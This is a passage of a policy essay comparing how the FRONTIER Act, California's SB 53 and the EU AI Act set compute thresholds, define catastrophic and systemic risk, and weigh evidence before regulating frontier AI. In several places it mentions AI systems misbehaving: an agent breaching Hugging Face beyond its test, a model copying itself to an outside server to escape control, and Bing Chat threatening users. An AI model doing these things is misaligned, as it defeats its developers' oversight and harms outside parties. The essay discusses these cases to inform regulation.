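A model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and used by 12,000 European businesses would meet the presumption about reach, but the Commission must still find that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Parliament and the Council have no vote on such a decision.

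A developer's right to contest a model's classification depends on how the Commission classified it. A company whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months, but it must give detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the company must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the designation in the EU courts.

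These powers do relatively little to limit growth in the number of companies covered. They do keep the Commission within the Act's basic categories, so it could not use a delegated act to add a model that only designs proteins. But they also mean that developers below the threshold cannot be sure from their compute figures alone that they will avoid the heavier duties.

The Commission may also be unable to designate an older model that is still dangerous, because the standard for designation rises as the best models improve. It could argue that the word "impact" covers such a model, but a provider would have grounds to object.

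### California's yearly recommendations

Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, the yearly review should keep the definitions in line with federal and international usage. Under the statute, the department should also favor definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

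Only the legislature can adopt a recommendation, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. If the department proposed a lower threshold on January 1, 2027, a legislator would have to introduce a bill, both houses pass it, and the governor sign it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, though two-thirds majorities could make it effective sooner. If the legislature did nothing, the threshold would stay at 10^26.

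Earlier proposals gave officials more power. The final text of SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation. Early versions of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, but legislators later replaced that power with recommendations from the department. The attorney general also brings the lawsuits under SB 53, so the early versions would have let one office decide which companies the law covered and then sue them.

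Under California's arrangement, officials can neither expand coverage nor reduce it. If training with 10^26 operations became cheap enough for a start-up, the department could not excuse that company from the duties that apply to every frontier developer, although the $500 million revenue test would exempt it from the framework duty. The Office of Emergency Services does have some flexibility over reporting. According to MultiState, it can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they are at least as strict.

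The legislature can expand the mandate in any direction, whether or not the department has recommended the change. It could lower the compute threshold, replace it with a capability test or add new harms. When it passed the law, the legislature expected that it might need to make such changes. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 acknowledges possible future risks from smaller systems and recommends that later safety laws use more than computing power to define their scope.

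### A dangerous ability below the threshold

Suppose a university runs a controlled trial in 2028. Novices who use a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations get as far toward making a pathogen as novices did in 2026 with a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26. The developer used little more than a third of the earlier compute, a reduction well within the efficiency gains researchers have estimated. The trial makes the risk foreseeable, though nobody has yet been harmed.

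Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could respond to the trial by declining to raise the threshold, but could not lower it or designate the model. The Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders would not cover the model either, because they apply only to frontier models. The company might cooperate voluntarily, and other laws, such as those against biological weapons, would still apply. Congress would have to pass a new law to put the model under the bill's duties.

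In the EU, this model would already be above the 10^25 threshold. If training it had taken only 4 × 10^24 operations, the Commission could consider designating it. California's Department of Technology could recommend a lower threshold in its next report.

There are good reasons to accept the American result. Lowering a threshold puts legal duties on people who had none, and elected representatives are easier to hold responsible for that choice than an appointed official. A regulator may also overestimate risks in its own field, since it will probably be blamed more for a disaster than for an unnecessary audit. A raise-only rule stops it from lowering the threshold on the basis of a theory. The rule also assures a small developer that if all its models stay below 10^26 operations, no later regulation can make it a frontier developer by changing the threshold.

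The main argument against requiring legislation to lower the threshold is that it may arrive too late. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called moving his AI package through Congress "a frustratingly slow process" in September 2026, as Saxena reported. He still hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a first hearing in November. An amendment to lower the threshold would have to pass the same Congress, and anyone might be able to download the model in the meantime.

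The rule also makes it easier to lobby for less regulation than for more. A company that wants a higher threshold can ask the Under Secretary, while a safety group that wants a lower one must persuade both chambers of Congress and usually the president. Even if each increase seems reasonable when the agency makes it, several could leave the mandate much narrower than Congress intended.

The raise-only rule is easiest to justify as a bar on general reductions. Cutting the US threshold to 10^25 would cover many more models at once, and regulators would have no evidence that most of them were dangerous. The case for the rule is much weaker when a regulator wants to designate one model after a trial like the one above. Congress could keep the rule but let the regulator designate individual models if it had test results to support the decision. The regulator could then act on a foreseeable risk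 without gaining authority over merely possible ones, and most small developers would keep the assurance that the present bill gives them.

### Computer export limits from 1991 to 2006

The United States has regulated a fast-moving technology with a numerical limit before. In the 1990s, it controlled exports of powerful computers by their speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like a training-compute threshold, this limit didn't require officials to test what anyone could do with a machine, because they could calculate its speed from its design.

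In 1991 the government set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. In 1996 it introduced a system that sorted countries into four tiers. For the third tier, which included Russia, China and India, exporters needed a license to sell machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers or above 7,000 to civilian buyers.

In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister revealed that a nuclear weapons laboratory had bought American computers. The manufacturer, Silicon Graphics, had sold them without a license. Congress responded that November by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country, even to a civilian buyer. Other departments had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter had to apply for a license.

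The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and then waiting 180 days. Presidents Clinton and Bush raised it five times in less than three years.

| Decision | Notification level for third-tier countries (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
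| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The final level was 95 times the first, a doubling about every eight months. The limit still lagged behind the market. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so fast that export controls applied to it. Because of the 180-day wait, the level that Clinton announced in February 2000 did not take effect until August, the same month he announced the next one. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

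The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized the reasoning behind these increases. In 1998 it examined the 1996 changes, which relied heavily on a study in which Stanford researchers argued that such computers were becoming too widely available to control. GAO found too little evidence for that claim and no proper assessment of what other countries could do with the computers. In 2002 it found similar weaknesses in the case for the 190,000 MTOPS threshold.

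This criticism applies to section 3(f). The FRONTIER Act also requires published reasons and a 180-day wait, but a regulator can meet both requirements with a weak analysis. It could show that many companies now exceed 10^26 operations, but not that their models are safe. For export controls, wide availability was at least relevant, because a license requirement achieves little if the buyer can get a similar machine elsewhere. But a safety duty can still be useful when dozens of companies sell models with the same dangerous ability.

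The history also partly supports the raise-only design. After the 1997 law took effect, every change to the notification level was an increase, and officials had little use for a power to lower it. When lawmakers wanted tighter control, they passed a statute within a year of the Russian disclosure. But Congress acted only after the computers had reached the weapons laboratory. Waiting for a similar event could do far more harm if the danger were an engineered pathogen.

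Raising the limit did not solve a deeper problem with the metric. By 2000, a buyer could link many ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a cluster that did the work of a controlled machine. That December, GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective and called for experts to look for alternatives.

In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, which counted high-precision calculations and weighted them by the kind of processor. An ordinary processor had a weight of 0.3, so one that performed 10 billion such calculations a second counted as 3 billion. A machine with 250 of these processors scored 0.75 trillion, the new limit for third-tier countries.

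That change came more than five years after GAO's warning. Training compute may become outdated as a measure in a similar way, since a model trained below the threshold can gain ability from extra computation when it answers, and a company can run many small models together. The Commission could add other indicators to its test, and California's legislature could rewrite its definition. Under section 3(f), the Under Secretary could only raise the number of training operations, even if the evidence showed that training compute was the wrong measure.

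## How laws define the harm

Even a developer above the thresholds has duties only for certain kinds of harm. Suppose a large company trains a model that could help someone make a nerve agent and could also write messages that sway voters. Under the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, the company's safety framework must cover the nerve agent risk but not the risk to voters. In the EU, the company has to assess both risks.

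The US laws list specific harms, and only the legislature can add to the list. The EU AI Act describes the harm in general terms and requires the provider to look for risks that fit that description.

### Catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act

Under the House of Representatives text, a catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
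- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model takes one of three routes: it assists with a weapon, commits certain acts without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or a user.

The bill defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". In negligence cases, American courts ask whether a reasonable person would have anticipated harm of that general kind, and they might apply that test here. "Material" presumably rules out very remote chances, but the bill sets no minimum probability.

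The model does not have to be the main cause of the harm. Its contribution is probably too small to count if a terrorist group uses it to translate a manual, but probably material if the model works out why the group's bacterial culture keeps dying.

Deaths and property damage have separate minimums and can't be added together. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of equipment would reach neither minimum. Property includes intangible things such as data, but a fall in share prices does not count as damage. If an attack wiped a bank's records and cut the value of its shares by $5 billion, only the damage to the records would count.

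A model's help in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon counts if that help "is not publicly available". A model's acts without meaningful oversight count if they are cyberattacks, or if they would be murder, assault, extortion or theft had a person committed them. Theft by a model under a gang's close supervision would therefore not count as an act without oversight, though the weapon rule might still apply if the model had helped build a cyber weapon.

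The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially, but it adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

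### How SB 53 differs

SB 53 uses the same casualty and property damage figures and nearly the same routes to harm. *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, a law firm's summary by Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, sets out the law's wording. The main differences concern weapons and the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
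|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" assistance | Assistance that is "not publicly available" |
| Kinds of weapon | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber |
| Theft of a model's parameters | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable |

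California's test for weapons depends on how good the help is, while the federal test depends on whether people could already get that help elsewhere. A model that coaches a user through laboratory technique might give expert-level help even if every step is in a textbook.

The federal wording could also become circular. Once one company releases a model that gives everyone dangerous help, a second company whose model gives the same help could argue that it is already publicly available. The exclusion for public information prevents this argument by requiring "a source other than a foundation model", but the weapon route does not repeat those words. A court might treat them as implied or conclude that Congress left them out on purpose. Congress could settle the matter by adding them.

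### Systemic risk in the EU

Article 3 of the AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of its actual or reasonably foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that other companies build on the model. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and it does not list the ways the harm must come about.

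The Code of Practice names four risks that every provider signing its safety chapter must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes attacks or accidents easier or more severe.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

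The provider must then look for other risks, starting with a list of those that could come from the model. The Code suggests areas to consider, such as major accidents, public mental health, privacy, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power. The provider examines how each risk would arise and spread, given what the model can do, how it tends to behave and how people will use it. A risk that would spread quickly or be hard to reverse is more likely to count as systemic. The provider decides which risks are systemic, develops scenarios for them, tests the model, and judges the results against acceptance criteria it wrote itself.

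A company that doesn't sign the Code must still assess systemic risks under the Act, though it can use another method.

If researchers found that a new model was seriously damaging its users' mental health, Congress would have to amend the FRONTIER Act before the Act's duties covered that harm. In the EU, without any change to the law, the provider could add the risk to its own assessment, or the Commission could object that the provider had missed it.

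The EU approach combines a fixed list of four risks with an open search for others. The provider runs that search, and each risk it finds means more work for it, so it may list few unless the Commission checks closely. The four named risks guard against this, since a signatory cannot decide that biological weapons, for example, are irrelevant to its model.

### Five test cases

**Many small harms.** Suppose a model gives bad medical advice that kills one person a week. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 would not treat this as a catastrophic risk. After a year 52 people would have died, but no single incident would have killed more than 50, and bad advice is not one of the routes to harm listed in either text.

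It is less clear whether fraud would count. An AI agent that acted alone and tricked two million people out of $600 each would steal $1.2 billion, and theft by false pretense is on the list. A regulator could call one coordinated campaign a single incident, but could hardly do so for thousands of unconnected frauds that used the same model. The EU definition does not require a single incident, so a provider might have to consider both the fraud and the medical advice. The provider could still argue that bad advice is not specific to the most advanced models, since weaker chatbots give it too.

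**Mass manipulation.** A campaign that uses a model to mislead millions of voters does not itself kill anyone or destroy property, so it falls outside the US definitions. Even if it led to a riot in which 60 people died, the model's conduct would not clearly count as murder or assault. Harmful manipulation is one of the EU's four named risks, and a provider that has signed the Code must assess it before anyone tries such a campaign.

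**Evading control without causing damage.** Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server and engineers delete the copy an hour later. The escape does not meet the casualty test, but it may be evidence that a later escape could meet it. The FRONTIER Act would also require the developer to report the escape within 72 hours, because loss of control is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 requires a report only if the loss of control caused death or bodily injury, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that increased catastrophic risk. An EU provider must consider loss of control even if it has never happened.

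In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began in an internal test that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu introduced his bill two days after the disclosure, but it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems that companies don't offer to third parties, so it might not cover a breach like the one that prompted it.

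In a statement released with the FRONTIER Act, Rep. Trahan's office described an AI system breaking out of its developer's testing environment as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but has no similar exemption for loss of control, which it does not define. OpenAI could argue that the agent only did what the test prompted it to do, and a regulator could answer that nobody had authorized the target.

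If a weapon recipe is already online, a model that merely repeats it falls within the exclusion for public information. A model that corrects a user's mistakes in following the recipe may be giving help that isn't available elsewhere. The EU has no equivalent exclusion. The test under the Code is whether the model makes an attack significantly easier, which it could do by gathering scattered public facts into a usable plan.

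If a model put a million accountants out of work, the US definitions would not apply, however large the lost wages. An EU provider might treat the job losses as a risk to economic security, but it would have to decide whether they came from the model's most advanced capabilities and were serious enough to count. Most providers would probably prefer to leave employment to other laws, but the Commission could disagree.

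### Who interprets the words

"Foreseeable", "materially contribute" and "evading control" are the easiest parts of the US definition to stretch. A regulator could call a risk foreseeable based on an argument alone, since the bill sets no standard of evidence. It could treat minor help as a material contribution. It could also decide that a shopping agent is evading control if it ignores a user's instruction to stop, though most such cases would not meet the casualty or property thresholds for catastrophic risk.

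The figures do not limit reports of lost control, so a broad reading of "lost control" could produce many reports about minor failures. That would burden developers much less than an order to withdraw a model.

Developers would be the first to interpret the definition, in their safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could influence their interpretation through the minimum requirements for those frameworks. For example, a rule that made every developer test whether its agents obey a stop command would give "evading control" a practical meaning without changing the definition. The Secretary of Commerce would interpret the same words when issuing an emergency order, and federal and state attorneys general would do so when suing a developer. Courts could reject any of these interpretations if a case reached them.

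A broad interpretation could also take power away from other regulators. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned that drafting problems could extend the July bill's preemption to state laws that protect patients and consumers. The clause on incident reporting, for example, covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without requiring a link to catastrophic risk. A state law that required developers to report dangerous errors in medical models might therefore be preempted. Trahan's November version would reduce this risk by preserving stronger state laws.

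### When mitigation is acceptable

The FRONTIER Act also defines acceptable mitigation as protection adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. Independent verification organizations, the licensed organizations that assess very large developers, would apply this standard.

Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and, after safeguards, a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths, or 100 expected deaths. If the verifier values each death at $13 million, roughly the figure US transport officials use, the risk comes to $1.3 billion and the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the risk comes to $13 billion and the model fails. Nobody can measure such chances precisely enough to tell these cases apart with confidence.

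The bill does not require this or any other calculation. It does not specify whether the benefits include the developer's profits, how many years to count, or whether to compare the model with a world without AI or with the next-best model on sale. A verifier that compared the model with a close competitor would find much smaller benefits.

The standard has no upper limit on risk either. At $13 million a life, a 1 percent chance of a million deaths counts as an expected cost of $130 billion. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion would pass, even if a cheap additional safeguard could halve the risk, and even if the benefits went to people other than those who might die.

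Each verifier would propose its own tests and methods when it applied for a license, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate, which would give both considerable discretion. A verifier would lose its license if models it had assessed failed the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer didn't make. That risk would give verifiers good reason to be cautious, but developers would choose their verifiers and might prefer lenient ones.

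Failing the standard has few direct consequences in the July text. A developer could be fined for refusing a verifier access or for not responding to a report, but not for inadequate mitigation alone. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised acceptable mitigation as the bill's "one public standard". It also asked for powers to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe was imminent.

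The proposal in Trahan's November summary would add such powers. If the definition stays the same, a judgment about benefits and risks that now mainly leads to a report could determine when the government may use those powers. The regulator would then have much more power over the same list of harms.

### Ball's argument about political pressure

Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie paper on entity thresholds, argued during the SB 1047 debate that even a narrow mandate over models would expand. His essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses SB 1047 as its example but is about any regulator of AI models.

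Ball assumes that over the next 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten the income of influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups will pressure regulators directly or through politicians. Both assumptions are plausible. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in 2026. The firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for laws on workers' welfare and civil rights as well as frontier safety.

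He then argues that the same large models will do most kinds of work, because general models tend to overtake specialized ones. Suppose parents start using AI to teach their children at home and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions ask the state to act, and the agency with the most expertise is the one that oversees frontier models. Although it has no power over education, it can regulate the company whose model is replacing the teachers.

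Ball also expected that an agency created to prevent catastrophes might have little to do, and that if serious attacks occurred, bodies such as the FBI would deal with them. He thought its staff would then look for ways to prove their value and protect their budget. This part of the argument looks weaker in 2026, because frontier models have carried out real intrusions. The FRONTIER Act would also give the Under Secretary plenty of work, including licensing verifiers and reviewing every incident report developers submit.

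A busy agency can also want political support. In Ball's example, officials reopen the company's safety paperwork and decide that its assurances about catastrophic risk are inadequate. They send a letter, demand internal records and perhaps sue. Legislators reward them with more staff and wider authority. SB 1047, as it stood when he wrote, would also have let the agency lower the compute threshold for fine-tuned models. He thought this could bring almost any model used in education or law under the agency's control.

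The FRONTIER Act blocks several of these steps. Replacing teachers does not count as a catastrophic risk under the Act, so the Secretary could not suspend a model for doing it. An emergency order would need written findings to continue past the provisional stage, and a court could set it aside. The Under Secretary cannot use rulemaking to add harms or lower the compute threshold. The bill also leaves states free to regulate how schools use AI, so state officials would be more suitable for the unions to lobby.

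A closed list of harms is less effective at stopping a regulator from using a listed harm as a pretext. A regulator that wanted to please the unions could cite biological weapons to justify burdening a company that sells AI tutoring. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer to check earlier findings, or set stricter minimum requirements for every framework. Each step might be lawful, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether the officials were worried about weapons.

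The standard for acceptable mitigation also gives such a regulator a way to consider harms that the definition of catastrophic risk excludes. Job losses cannot count as a catastrophic risk, but a verifier might subtract them from the model's anticipated benefits. If it decided that AI tutoring did more harm than good, it would weigh the same weapons risk against fewer benefits. Congress could prevent this by requiring an absolute limit on catastrophic risk, or by stating which benefits and harms count.

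Ball's concern applies more directly to the EU, where officials could ask a provider to examine effects on society without inventing a pretext. Those effects would still have to be significant and specific to the most advanced models.

Ball's argument ends with a later legislature widening the regulator's mandate, and no definition of harm can prevent that. But a legislature could also create a broad mandate where no agency exists. One reader commented on the essay that a scandal would lead politicians to regulate AI anyway, and that a law written in a panic would probably be broader and worse. On that view, a small regulator with a short list of harms might make a larger one less likely.

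## Observed, foreseeable and merely possible risks

After deciding which harms count, a legislature must decide how much evidence a regulator needs before acting on one. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover "foreseeable" risks. Lawmakers could set a higher bar by letting the regulator act only on observed risks. The hypothetical Model Safety Office described earlier could then do nothing about AI-designed pathogens until someone had made one.

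### The case for waiting

If argument alone can justify a power, a regulator that starts with pathogens can move on to stock-market crashes and mass persuasion. Its scope has no clear limit, because people can always think of another possible harm. Observed harms are limited in number, and requiring an incident ties the regulator's mandate to facts that a court can check.

The harms of acting early are also more certain than the benefits. A company that delays a model loses sales this year, and patients wait longer for any drug the model would have helped to find, even if the catastrophe the delay was meant to prevent would never have happened.

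Mistakes in regulating a harm that has not yet occurred are hard to detect. If a regulator blocks a model and no attack follows, its officials can credit the rule and its critics can say there was never any danger. An unnecessary rule could therefore last for decades. With an observed harm, officials can at least compare the number of injuries before and after the rule took effect.

In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote to Governor Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. They also objected to the bill's emphasis on "hypothetical risks". In his veto message, Newsom called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these objections in order to answer them.

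They also quote two academic versions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost all mental tasks), because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors took the milder view that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, which would still allow measures that are cheap or easy to reverse.

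Regulators also have limited time, and officials who spend the year on engineered pandemics have less of it for the everyday failures of existing software. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper for a hearing, contrasted frontier risks, which were then "speculative and remote", with the failures of software that scores patients, tenants and job applicants. Hundreds of US hospitals used a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. Toronto relied on software to judge when bacteria made its beaches unsafe, and the beaches stayed open on 64 percent of the unsafe days. The committee also warned, however, that the remote risks could be catastrophic.

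### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the opposite of waiting for harm. In its strong form, it requires anyone who wants to use a possibly dangerous technology to show first that the technology is safe.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the early 2000s that this principle rules out every option, because regulation creates risks too. Blocking a medical model might prevent misuse but leave some cancers undiagnosed. In his view, people who find the principle helpful are usually considering only one set of risks.

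Noam Kolt, a legal scholar who wants governments to do more about catastrophic AI risks, accepts much of this criticism. He notes that some pandemic lockdowns harmed people by reducing their access to health care, and that onerous limits on AI could slow the development of tools that make it safer.

Sunstein's objection is a good reason to consider the costs of regulation, but not a reason to wait for harm to occur. A regulator allowed to consider only observed harms also looks at one set of risks and ignores the others.

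### How waiting can hide the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that waits for evidence may never get it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have reasons not to share it. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent in court could obtain an email in which an engineer described a fault. Unless a law requires safety records, a company can reduce its legal risk by keeping fewer of them.

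A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that the earlier successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings about that flight.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They concede that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because the less anyone knows about a model, the more there is to learn from its developer's records.

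"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 process measures that would apply whatever the risk turned out to be. Developers would have to register frontier models, commission outside risk assessments, document their security and shutdown procedures, and report incidents, among other things. Courts could compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors, so a company could no longer protect itself by writing little down. By the paper's count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States had adopted one, a government AI institute. California and New York have since enacted some of the others.

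Casper and colleagues also point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. These cases show that a demand for evidence can be insincere. They do little to establish whether any particular AI risk is real, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real.

A common objection to disclosure is that it leads to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues agree that it can, but only if the information persuades policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence. This answer assumes that officials use the information honestly, unlike the regulator in Ball's hypothetical, which reopened a company's safety paperwork to please a teachers' union.

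### Harms that come without warning

Kolt is concerned with rare but very large harms, which he calls "algorithmic black swans" after Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. In one of his examples, attackers exploit a flaw in the AI systems that control aviation to cause a disaster on the scale of September 11, which sets off a war. No compensation could make up for the losses, so a regulator that waited for such an event before acting would have failed at its main task.

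Kolt also cites David Collingridge's dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, society depends on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. Kolt thinks early rules can keep more options open if regulators can revise them.

He therefore wants regulators to test their methods. They might offer rewards to people who find vulnerabilities in high-risk systems, vary the rewards at random to see which work best, and then plant a few flaws to check whether anyone finds them. This would also help with Sunstein's problem, because officials would learn which rules have costs greater than their benefits.

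The strength of Kolt's argument depends on whether small harms come before large ones. Minor break-ins will probably precede a cyberattack that shuts down a country's hospitals, so a regulator limited to observed risks could act on the break-ins. The regulator might get no such warning of an engineered pathogen.

### What California's experts counted as evidence

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to advise the state on AI safeguards. Their working group reported in June 2025. Two of its leading members, Fei-Fei Li and Rishi Bommasani, were among the 17 authors who had called for a high standard of evidence the year before.

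In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that harms can count before anyone has observed them. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They said policymakers should also use comparisons with other industries, simulations, and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail.

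One comparison is with climate change. Researchers at ExxonMobil modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain such projections were. Independent assessment of the projections at the time might have let governments act on them before the damage was visible.

The comparison with climate models has limits, because those models rest on well-understood physics and AI has no equivalent theory. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call the scientific foundations of modern AI immature. Whether a simulated agent goes rogue may depend on details of the test that are absent from ordinary use.

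Bommasani and colleagues drew on an international scientific review to sort risks by the state of the evidence. Scams, biased outputs and privacy violations were among the established harms. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was unclear but growing. For all of these risks, they wanted policymakers to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

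This standard would let a government act on foreseeable risks as well as observed ones. It is less clear about how much evidence a government should need to use each power. The working group took no position on any bill, but it recommended measures that would produce more evidence, including public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, relies mainly on disclosure and incident reporting.

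### An expected-loss calculation

Economists often value an uncertain harm by multiplying the size of the loss by its probability. Suppose an AI-assisted attack would kill 100,000 people and destroy $700 billion of property. At $13 million per death, the total loss is $2 trillion. A proposed rule would halve the chance of such an attack and cost $1 billion a year in compliance and delayed products.

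| Chance of an attack each year without the rule | Expected loss prevented each year | Is the rule worth $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | No |

Experience won't show which row is right soon enough to be useful. The probability of ten years without an attack is 90 percent if the annual chance is 1 in 100, and 99.9 percent if it is 1 in 10,000, so ten quiet years are weak evidence either way. Ruling out the 1 in 100 figure with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 quiet years, and the models would have changed completely by then.

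Suppose a skeptical legislator gives the higher figure a 5 percent chance of being right and the lower one a 95 percent chance. On average, the rule would prevent about $595 million in losses a year, so she votes against it. If she knew which figure was correct, she could adopt the rule only when it was needed. That knowledge would be worth up to $450 million a year (5 percent of the $9 billion net benefit). No disclosure law could provide such certainty, but even a small part of that value could cover the cost of extensive disclosure requirements. The calculation supports Casper and colleagues' view that ignorance is a reason to require disclosure.

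Sunstein suggests the maximin principle for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. Under this principle, a regulator chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it is usually a poor guide to policy, but useful when the worst outcome is catastrophic and its probability is unknown.

Maximin would not justify the rule in the example. The rule only halves the chance of an attack, so the worst case is the same $2 trillion loss with or without it. Maximin would justify a ban that made the attack impossible if the ban's worst consequence was less severe than that loss.

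Kolt would give extra weight to worst-case outcomes in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If the regulator counted the attack's cost twice, the rule would break even at an annual attack probability of 1 in 2,000. The regulator would still need a good estimate of the actual probability to decide whether the rule was justified.

### Matching the power to the evidence

A legislature can set different standards of evidence for different powers. It can let the regulator demand information when evidence of a risk is weak, and require much stronger evidence for powers that do more damage if officials are wrong.

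| Evidence | Power | Cost if the risk turns out not to exist |
|---|---|---|
| An argument only | Require disclosure and incident reports | Unnecessary paperwork |
| Tests, trends or a known causal route | Require independent audits | Auditors' fees and staff time, and some exposure of company secrets |
| Strong evidence that serious harm is close | Suspend a model | Lost revenue, and users lose a useful product |

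An observed risk would justify at least an audit. It would justify suspension only if serious harm was likely soon, because a past incident does not mean another is imminent.

The FRONTIER Act provides a similar range of powers, but only suspension depends on the evidence. Audits depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* A small developer whose model had failed a safety test could therefore avoid an audit that a large developer with a harmless model would have to pay for.

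If a regulator can order an audit only after a test reveals a problem, and only the developer can run the test, the developer can avoid the audit by not testing. Casper and colleagues' plan avoids this by requiring outside assessments regardless of the evidence. A cheaper solution would be to make developers run a few standard tests and publish the results, and to audit some companies at random.

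Officials could also change a risk's grade by describing it differently. "An AI agent breaks into a computer" is an observed risk, but "an AI agent shuts down the power grid" is not. Congress could require the regulator to publish the exact risk it was acting on and its evidence, so that a court could check whether the evidence matched that risk.

### The agent incidents of 2026

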